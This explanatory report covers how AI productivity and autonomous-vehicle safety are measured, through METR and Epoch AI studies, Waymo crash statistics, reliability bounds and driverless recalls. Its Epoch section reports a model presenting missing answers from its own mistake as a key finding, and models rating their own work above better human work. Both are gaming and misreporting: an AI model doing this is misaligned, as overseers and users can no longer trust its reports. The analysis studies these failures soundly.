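Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to join METR's trial for that reason. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. For example, if a developer has ten tasks that take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 15% of the developer's time. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

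Some of this selection already occurred in the first trial. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they withheld tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. They also left out large, open-ended tasks because these were harder to describe in advance, though AI might have saved more time on them. The 19% slowdown may therefore be too pessimistic an estimate for these developers' work as a whole.

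The later trial also had trouble with its outcome measure. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. Others wrote more documentation or better code in one condition than in the other. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. A trial with real users avoids the artificial conditions of a benchmark, but it is representative only if people submit their ordinary work.

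METR has since tried to remove the selection of tasks by giving everyone the same one. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had an AI model, nobody had to agree to work without one. However, the pilot compared two models on a single task, so it doesn't show how much time AI saves compared with no AI, or whether the speed-up is similar on other work.

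Company data avoid the problem of volunteers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so the economists could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not. Coding became more productive, but the gain did not fully carry over to the firms' software output. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

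This fits METR's merge review, since an agent can pass its tests and still create work for the person who checks the code. It also matters for any safety claim that relies on human review. If agents produce more code than reviewers can examine carefully, the reviewers no longer work as they did during testing, and it is wrong to assume that the system is unchanged.

### Research and office work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* compared this index with six models' results on tasks that Epoch's staff do. People graded the results by the standard they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the index, but on the real tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points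 below Fable 5.2. No model met the employee standard on any task.

A similar test in October gave six models 11 tasks across five kinds of work, from graphic design to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt per task without human help. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They were also close on the index, so nearly equal index scores went with equal results on real work in October and with a 17-point difference in November.

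With so few tasks, part of such a difference can be chance. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average over 11 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. Epoch's tests are therefore stronger evidence that the index leaves something out than they are of the exact gap between two models.

An index also averages skills that matter unequally to a particular employer. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but in software engineering Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. A company that mostly writes software would choose the wrong model if it went by the overall score, even if every benchmark in the index were accurate, because the mix of benchmarks doesn't represent the company's mix of work.

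Hong and colleagues suggest two other reasons why benchmark scores are stronger than economic results. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. Such training is a form of uncorrected selection. Testing with new questions of the same kind wouldn't fully correct it, because the model has learned the style of the test as well as particular answers.

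#### What a score of 65% means

In the October test, a model's work satisfied an average of 65% of the grading criteria. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. The same outputs therefore have a failure rate of 35% by the first measure and 100% by the second, and an employer could not use a bound on the first rate to learn how often the work was ready to use.

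Averaging scores across criteria also hides how serious an error is. In a pilot experiment on other language models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A report with this mistake can meet most of its grading criteria and still lead a reader to a false conclusion.

In the November test, the models also rated their own output above better work by people. A developer who replaced human graders with these models would have measured a much smaller gap between AI and human work.

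### Benchmarks that underestimated performance

Benchmarks can also be too strict. SWE-bench takes its tests from the patches that people originally wrote, and OpenAI points out that such tests may check for one particular solution instead of any solution that works. To look for this error, METR gave its maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests. These covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for one of them. That is a rate of 3.7%, though with so few issues the 95% upper bound is 16%. In this sample, accepting bad patches was a much bigger problem than rejecting good ones.

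The choice of tasks can make a benchmark harder than the work it represents. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now use AI for part of that work. The remaining tasks can measure progress but not the share of Epoch's work that AI can do, because the test leaves out work that a model already does well. Epoch raises a similar doubt about APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks for bankers, consultants and lawyers. Professionals wrote the tasks, but the benchmark's developers then used language models to help make them harder, and it is unclear how far this moved the tasks away from ordinary work.

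Results also go out of date. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human evaluators judge an AI agent's work on a real freelance project to be at least as good as a paid professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent met that standard on only 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models with better supporting software complete substantially more. The 2.5% figure therefore doesn't describe these newer systems.

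For a chatbot that gives medical advice, a benchmark that is too hard makes the upper bound on the failure rate too high, which is wasteful but safe. A benchmark that is too hard is unsafe when a developer tests whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, because a low score is then the reassuring result. If the grader rejects attacks that would work, or the model gets one attempt where a real attacker would give it feedback and try again, the developer's upper bound on the model's success rate will be too low.

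## What crash statistics from driverless fleets can confirm

A driverless fleet provides the most direct test of a safety claim based on simulation, because the streets, other drivers and injuries are real. The test works well for harms that are common enough to measure. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, has driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, and its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. Deaths are much rarer, and even this many miles are too few to show whether the cars cause fewer of them.

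### How many miles a test takes

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, American traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, with miles in place of simulated runs, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 3/0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

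Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculation for more common harms and for stronger claims, all at 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, after a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Lower than the human rate, if truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

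The first row is the best case because it assumes no deaths. After one death, the distance needed to support the same claim rises to about 435 million miles, and after two to about 580 million. The figures in the last row are large because a 20% improvement is hard to distinguish from luck. If driverless cars prevented 80% of deaths, there would be an 87% chance that 580 million miles of driving would show they are safer than human drivers.

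The human benchmark also changes over time. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that takes decades to match the human rate from one year may still have a higher death rate than human drivers do by then.

### Whether earlier evidence can shorten the test

Engineers had already met this problem in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In the early 1990s Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing alone can't establish ultra-high reliability. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that if we start with no opinion about a system and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without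 failing. Butler and Finelli argued that redundancy doesn't solve the problem. Several independent programs would rarely fail together, but showing that their failures are independent takes just as much testing.

Nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it, however. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use *conservative Bayesian inference* to combine road miles with what an assessor already believes. Strigini is one of the authors. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as being 90% sure that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Many probability distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one least favourable to the car. If nobody has died, this distribution puts the 90% at exactly 100 times safer and the other 10% just above the human rate, where a dangerous car is hardest to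 tell from a safe one. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car is no worse than human drivers is at least

0.9 × e^(−εn) / (0.9 × e^(−εn) + 0.1 × e^(−pn))

where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is a hundredth of it. This reaches 95% after 69 million miles. The answer depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Initial belief that the car is 100 times safer | Miles needed without a death |
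|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the same formula. An assessor who is 50% sure needs about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock require. One who starts at 95% has reached the target before the car moves. (The 95% here is a probability that the claim is true, unlike the confidence level of a simulation bound.)

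With a 90% starting belief, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The formula allows for a car so safe that it would have one fatal event in 10^15 miles, and after a death the least favourable distribution puts the whole 90% on such a car. A car that safe would almost never have had the death, so the death is strong evidence that the car falls in the dangerous 10%.

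Zhao and colleagues suggest that the starting belief could come from simulation, from checks on simple backup systems and from the record of similar designs. A simulation bound can therefore shorten a road test, but only as far as the assessor trusts the simulated environment to be faithful to the real one. A co-author of the method concedes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list message, that "strong claims remain hard to prove". *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the approach to tests in which one failure makes another more likely.

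### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's safety claim is implied. The company checks each software release against its own acceptance criteria, but its public safety page reports crash rates without giving an upper limit on crashes that the fleet had to meet. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

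| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact and cover only chance variation in the crash counts. The first row is also sensitive to missing records, because Waymo leaves a crash out of that category until it obtains the police report. Three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to about 90%.

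*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed version by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The largest total reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes (interval 87–99%) and 91% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment (76–98%) than human drivers. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. There was little evidence on serious injuries at that point, since Electrek (2025) lists only two such crashes.

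The reduction in injury crashes has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. The distance has since grown 38-fold and the service has reached new cities, yet the figure is now 82%. A 2024 forecast that the early reduction would continue would have been about right, though the comparison isn't exact because Waymo has since changed its benchmark.

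#### The choice of benchmark

Waymo has to construct a human benchmark because no human drivers cover the same streets at the same hours as its cars. The company starts from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. Since March 2025, according to release notes from Waymo (2025), it has also given more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. This raises the benchmark crash rate if the cars spend more time in dense, crash-prone districts.

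Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks have no such correction, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse on those outcomes than it is.

Drivers of new cars are a tougher comparison, because their cars have better safety features. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles and summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for all drivers, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest vehicles. Professional drivers might be a better match for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen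 and Shladover, 2024) made that comparison in San Francisco, but Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles there. Waymo replies that no public data cover professional drivers across a wide range of outcomes, and that it wants to measure its effect on existing traffic, including drunk and distracted drivers.

These choices affect how large the reduction is much more than whether there is one. The benchmark for injury crashes would have to be 5.6 times too high for Waymo's cars to be no safer than human drivers.

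#### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded nonprofit, published its own analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Accounting only for sampling error, the reduction is between about 59% and 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

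The two analyses agree much less about individual cities:

| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis to June 2026 | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS analysis to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | −84% | +4% |

Of the four cities, San Francisco has Waymo's largest reduction in one column and nearly its smallest in the other. The columns measure different outcomes over different periods, and IIHS had few miles from Austin. Waymo's benchmark also matters, because its cars have similar injury rates in San Francisco and Phoenix (0.67 and 0.56 per million miles), but the human rate it uses is much higher in San Francisco (6.71) than in Phoenix (1.95). The overall result is therefore more trustworthy than any ranking of cities.

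IIHS also warns that the federal reporting system is too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless fleets. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the other companies' crash rates, and Waymo's record is evidence only about its own cars.

#### Other criticism

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that robotaxis make mistakes a person wouldn't, such as driving into floodwater. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that what matters is how often each kind of dangerous mistake happens. This is a good reply for injuries, since Waymo's total includes injuries from strange mistakes.

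Crash statistics don't settle whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated that the company would need perhaps 20 years without a fatality to show that it was no worse than an average driver, and criticised it for suggesting that it was already saving lives. Waymo now covers far more miles, but accepts that they are too few for a statistical test of fatal crashes, which it doesn't report separately.

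Automated cars may also drive worse in poor light. Gizmodo describes a study that matched crashes of automated and human-driven cars and found that the automated ones had fewer accidents than the human-driven ones in general, but 5.25 times as many at dawn and dusk. Waymo's main comparison can't confirm or rule this out for its own cars, because the human mileage data are annual averages that aren't broken down by time of day.

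### The reconstructed fatal crashes

Waymo had also used simulation to study deaths directly. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what its software would have done in each driver's place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These published results aren't a simulation bound, because they have no confidence level and don't give a failure rate per mile. After its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) cited the reconstructions among its evidence that the cars can reduce deaths. At the average human rate, 0.01 deaths would be expected over that distance.

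The fleet has still driven too few miles to test the prediction. At the 2013 national rate, there would be about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo prevented 82% of them, there would be about 0.5. At least one person has died in a crash with a driverless Waymo in that period, a motorcyclist who ran into the back of one in September 2025. Even if that was the only death, chance could explain the low count, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 21% chance of one death or none. The national rate is also only a rough guide, because it includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison excludes.

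Less severe crashes offer an indirect check. The simulations implied that Waymo's software would rarely start a crash but would sometimes fail to avoid one started by someone else. In the fleet, injury crashes involving only the Waymo vehicle are down by 97%, while front-to-rear collisions are down by only 48%. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a journalist read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo that hit another road user and could plausibly share the blame. Waymo wrote the reports itself, but both sets of figures fit what the simulations implied.

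Past human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only a driverless car would make. Understanding AI found that Waymo's errors were mostly stopping in the wrong place or staying there too long. Reconstructions of crashes that human drivers caused would contain few such situations, so they didn't represent some of the risks the software introduces.

### Repeated failures behind a good average

Suppose a software fault causes one injury crash every 10 million miles. Over Waymo's total distance, it would cause 27 injury crashes. Adding them to Waymo's record would only lower its reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 80%. That average would still look excellent, but an engineer reading the crash reports would see a defect that needed fixing.

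A fault that hasn't yet hurt anyone doesn't appear in the injury rate. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, even if the car contributed to them, for example by stopping in a dangerous place. It does this because police data on human drivers also omit vehicles that weren't touched.

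The intervals also assume that crashes are independent, which is reasonable for thousands of human drivers who make separate mistakes. But Waymo's cars share software, so a bad update could cause many crashes in one week after years of good results.

### New software, new cities and new roads

Many versions of the software drove the 271.3 million miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the strict rule that tests support a reliability claim only for the version that was tested. Under that rule, Waymo would have to discard most of the record after each major update. Waymo pools all the versions because smaller groups would have too few crashes to compare. About 100 million of the miles come from the first half of 2026, so the pooled record leans towards recent software, but it still can't show that the next release will be as safe.

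Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing a driverless car needs after a change. Suppose a car has completed the 69 million miles required under a starting belief of 90%, and then moves to a second city or receives a new version of its software. If the assessor is certain that the car is no more dangerous than before, the car needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million further miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the original test, because the assessor's belief about the new conditions is weaker than the belief that supported the first result.

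Early results from a new city can look conclusive when the fleet has driven too few miles to be sure. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, based on 8.6 million miles without one. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, so a fleet with the human crash rate would have about a 15% chance of having none. The 87% reduction in injury crashes there is much better evidence, because human drivers would have had about 55.

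Moving to freeways is a larger change than moving to a new city, because speeds are higher and a stopped car is more dangerous. Waymo has driven few freeway miles and excludes them from its comparison until it has enough. The published record therefore provides no estimate of how safe its cars are on freeways, however many miles they drive on city streets.

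## Failures of driverless fleets in service, 2023 to 2026

Waymo's fleet has injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but a fleet with such a record can still make the same dangerous mistake repeatedly. Recall filings are the best public source on such mistakes. A company that finds a safety defect in its cars reports the defect, its history and the remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. In a driverless car, the defect is usually in the software, and the company usually fixes it by updating every car.

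Cruise, which was a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo filed these recalls, among others:

| Recall | What the cars did | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, April 2023 | Misjudged the movement of a two-section bus | 300 |
| Cruise, November 2023 | Tried to pull over after hitting a person on the ground | 950 |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus still had its stop signals out | 3,067 |
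| Waymo, May 2026 | Slowed but didn't stop for flooded lanes | 3,791 |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Mishandled police hand signals | 4,488 |

The first five counts come from the companies' filings, and the last two from Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. News reports differ on the November recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 vehicles, but that is the June figure. In each of the first five filings, the company estimates that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect, because they all run the same software.

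None of the companies' accounts of these failures cites a bound or a simulation result from before the cars went into service, so the claims are only implied. The filings usually explain what the software did wrong but seldom why the company's tests missed it, so identifying the assumption that failed takes some inference.

### Cruise's collision with a bus

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph, damaging the car's fender and injuring nobody. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible connection. Cruise explains in its April filing, *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), that the bus pulled out in front of the car, and its rear section then hid its front section. The software predicted that the hidden front would keep moving forward and that the rear would follow it. When the bus slowed down, the software relied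 on this prediction instead of the visible movement of the rear section, and braked too late.

In *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, Cruise wrote that its data and simulations showed the problem to be "exceptionally rare". Its cars had driven over 1 million driverless miles with no other crash of this kind. In simulation, a similar crash was extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions, because it required a particular combination of the vehicles' positions, the car's speed and the moment the bus slowed.

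The road data support that only weakly. One crash in 1 million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 210,000 miles. Cruise also introduced the fault in a software release dated January 12, ten weeks before the crash, so the cars drove only part of that distance with it. If they drove a third of their million miles in those weeks, the rate could have been as high as one every 70,000 miles.

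The claim "exceptionally rare" therefore depends on the simulations, for which Cruise did not publish the number of runs, a failure rate or a confidence level. The claim was an internal estimate made after the crash. Nobody could check it against later driving either, because Cruise updated all the affected cars within two days.

The assumption that most clearly failed was that the system would not change. The miles Cruise drove before January were evidence about software that did not yet have the fault. This is well supported, because Cruise traced the error to a specific release and described how it worked. It is less clear why Cruise's tests of that release missed the problem. They may not have included a bus that hid its own front section, or the simulated buses may have moved too predictably.

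### The dragged pedestrian

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. The car hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again, and it dragged her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It finally stopped because her body caused one of its wheels to spin, which the software registered as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

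The response of Cruise's software to a collision depended partly on where the impact was. In its November filing, also titled *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise states that the software classified this frontal impact as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Remote workers in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already moving.

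The assumption of representative conditions probably failed, because Cruise had not prepared its software for a person lying low in front of the car. The outside engineers found that the hardware and software had worked as designed. Cruise employees told the investigators that it was "unrealistic" to expect a car to keep track of a pedestrian through an impact like this, and called the situation an "insane hypothetical". People who see a situation that way are unlikely to include it in a test set.

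Koopman disputes that the situation was impossible to prepare for. Almost five seconds before the driverless car hit the woman, its predictions of her path and the other car's path were consistent with the other car hitting her, but the software didn't account for that possibility. If the driverless car had braked as soon as she entered its lane, it would not have touched her. The outside engineers also concede that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

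The misclassification is well established, since Cruise, the outside engineers and Koopman all agree on it. The explanation based on test conditions is more speculative, because the investigators left safety engineering out of their scope and the recall filing doesn't describe the tests Cruise ran before the crash.

#### One event every 10 to 100 million miles

Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and simulating comparable situations. It then estimated that this part of the software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. This is the only numerical estimate in any of the seven recalls. Cruise produced it internally after the event and gave no confidence level.

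Suppose the true rate is at the worse end, one event every 10 million miles. The chance of driving 1 million miles without one is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

so a fleet with this fault would have a clean record over its first million miles about 90% of the time. The same calculation for longer distances gives:

| Miles driven | Chance of no event at one per 10 million miles | Chance of no event at one per 100 million miles |
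|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 90% | 99% |
| 10 million | 37% | 90% |
| 30 million | 5% | 74% |
| 100 million | Under 0.01% | 37% |
| 300 million | Practically zero | 5% |

Cruise would have needed to drive about 30 million miles without this failure to rule out a rate of one per 10 million miles with 95% confidence, and about 300 million to rule out one per 100 million. The affected software dates back to October 26, 2021, so Cruise's cars had been running with the fault for almost two years when one of them dragged a person.

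An event this rare per mile is not rare for a big fleet. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). At that mileage, a fleet with Cruise's fault would have such a collision between once every five weeks and once a year.

Cruise's figure also covers only one fault. If a car's software has 100 different faults and each causes a serious collision every 100 million miles, together they cause one every million miles. An engineer could investigate each collision and correctly find that its cause was exceptionally rare, even though the car was dangerous.

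The crash does not by itself show that Cruise's estimate was too low, because Cruise estimated the rate of this fault only after it had caused a crash. If Cruise's cars had driven 5 million miles, for example, a fault with the lowest rate in the estimated range would have had only a 5% chance of showing up. But if the cars had 100 such faults, we would expect about five crashes in that distance, each from a fault that was very unlikely to cause one.

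Cruise then wrote an update and reported that, with it, the car would have stayed still on October 2. This check is necessary but not demanding, since the engineers designed the update with that crash in mind. It resembles choosing a controller using the same trials that are used to calculate its bound. Cruise did not immediately test the update in driverless service because it had paused its driverless fleet on October 26, shortly after California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled against it.

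### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights along major streets. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

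A remote-assistance system can fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. On a normal day, cars send 100 requests an hour, and no car waits. In a blackout they send 900 an hour, so the backlog grows by 300 every hour. After two hours, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait an hour for an answer.

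The main assumption that failed was that the cars' requests were independent of one another. A developer who tested dark signals one at a time, with a worker always free to answer, would have correctly found that the cars handle them well. But one power cut caused all 7,000 crossings of dark signals, so under the correction for dependent trials they count for little more than a single trial of how the whole service copes with a blackout.

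The assumption that the system had not changed also failed. Waymo writes that it set up the confirmation procedure during its early deployment, that the procedure had worked in smaller outages, and that the company is now adjusting it "to match our current scale". The software may have been the same as before, but the remote workers had more cars to help.

We can be fairly confident of this diagnosis because Waymo gave it and had little reason to invent an embarrassing cause. We don't know how badly the system was overloaded, because Waymo did not publish the number of requests, the number of workers or the length of the delays. Before Waymo gave its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several others in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The outage might have cut wireless communication, the cars might have rejected the workers' suggestions, or the company might have been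 bad at sorting and assigning requests that exceeded its capacity. Waymo's account fits the last explanation, but the others may also have contributed.

Smith also noticed in pictures from that day that some Waymos were blocking others. Clearing such a jam requires freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system handles each car separately. He describes the conditions as unusual but foreseeable. He and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote workers, and a federal advisory committee had recommended similar planning in late 2024.

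Waymo's main remedy is to alert its cars to power outages so that they cross dark signals more decisively. That should reduce requests in the next blackout, but it would help less in an emergency that caused the cars trouble for some other reason.

### Waymo and school buses

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, and wait until its red lights stop flashing and its stop arm folds in. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for buses.

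Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to two features of the software. The cars had long been designed not to get in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Together, these features meant the software could classify a car waiting at a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car out of the way.

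The first event that Waymo attributes to the fault occurred on September 22. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after a media report about a Waymo in Atlanta. The car had stopped beside a school bus, then driven around its front, close to children getting off, and along its other side past the stop arm. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while looking into a rise in such events. The company installed a fix between November 5 and November 17, and decided on December 2 to issue a recall. By its count, the fault had led to 12 citations and no collisions.

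This is the best-documented example of a changed system. Waymo names the release, the date and the mechanism, and states that the older feature had not caused the behaviour before the new release. It doesn't explain why its checks of the release missed the problem. The reason may be that driving data from the summer, when few school buses run, contained few of these encounters, but this is a guess.

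#### How Waymo checked the fix

Waymo's filing states that the update went out "following successful validation", but it doesn't describe the tests, the number of encounters with buses in them or the failure rate that Waymo would have accepted. NHTSA had asked for this kind of information on December 3, a week before Waymo submitted the filing. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, which tests and simulations Waymo had run, what measures it had used to judge safety, and when a remote worker may let a car pass a bus.

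A bound on the failure rate depends most on the number of encounters. Suppose Waymo's cars met 1,000 stopped school buses a week. Twelve violations in seven weeks would then be a failure rate of about 0.17%, and it would take 3,000 encounters without a violation, or three weeks of school, to show that the fix had brought the rate below 0.1%. Outsiders can't calculate the failure rate or the weeks needed without the real number of encounters.

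Waymo nevertheless said in early December that it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, and it declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports. This response implies that the cars were now safe enough around school buses, a more specific claim than the one implied by the decision to deploy.

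#### A wrong answer from a remote worker

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was loading children on the other side of the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

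The software had responded correctly until it acted on a remote worker's bad advice. A simulation of the same scene would miss the failure unless it also simulated the worker's mistakes. If Waymo tested its fix without remote workers, or with workers who always answered correctly, the test environment was not faithful to real service. If it tested the workers under easier conditions than they face on the job, the workers in service were in effect different from the ones it tested. The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause, and Waymo hasn't published enough to show which of these explanations applies.

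Human error limits how low the failure rate can go. If cars need help from workers in one of every ten encounters with a school bus, and the workers give the wrong answer one time in 100, the cars will pass buses illegally in 0.1% of encounters even if the software is perfect.

The Waymo was one of six vehicles that passed the stopped bus that morning, and the other five had human drivers. When Waymo's safety board decided on the December recall, it had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. Repeated violations don't necessarily refute a claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, but they are evidence against the narrower claim that the fix was sufficient.

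#### The federal query

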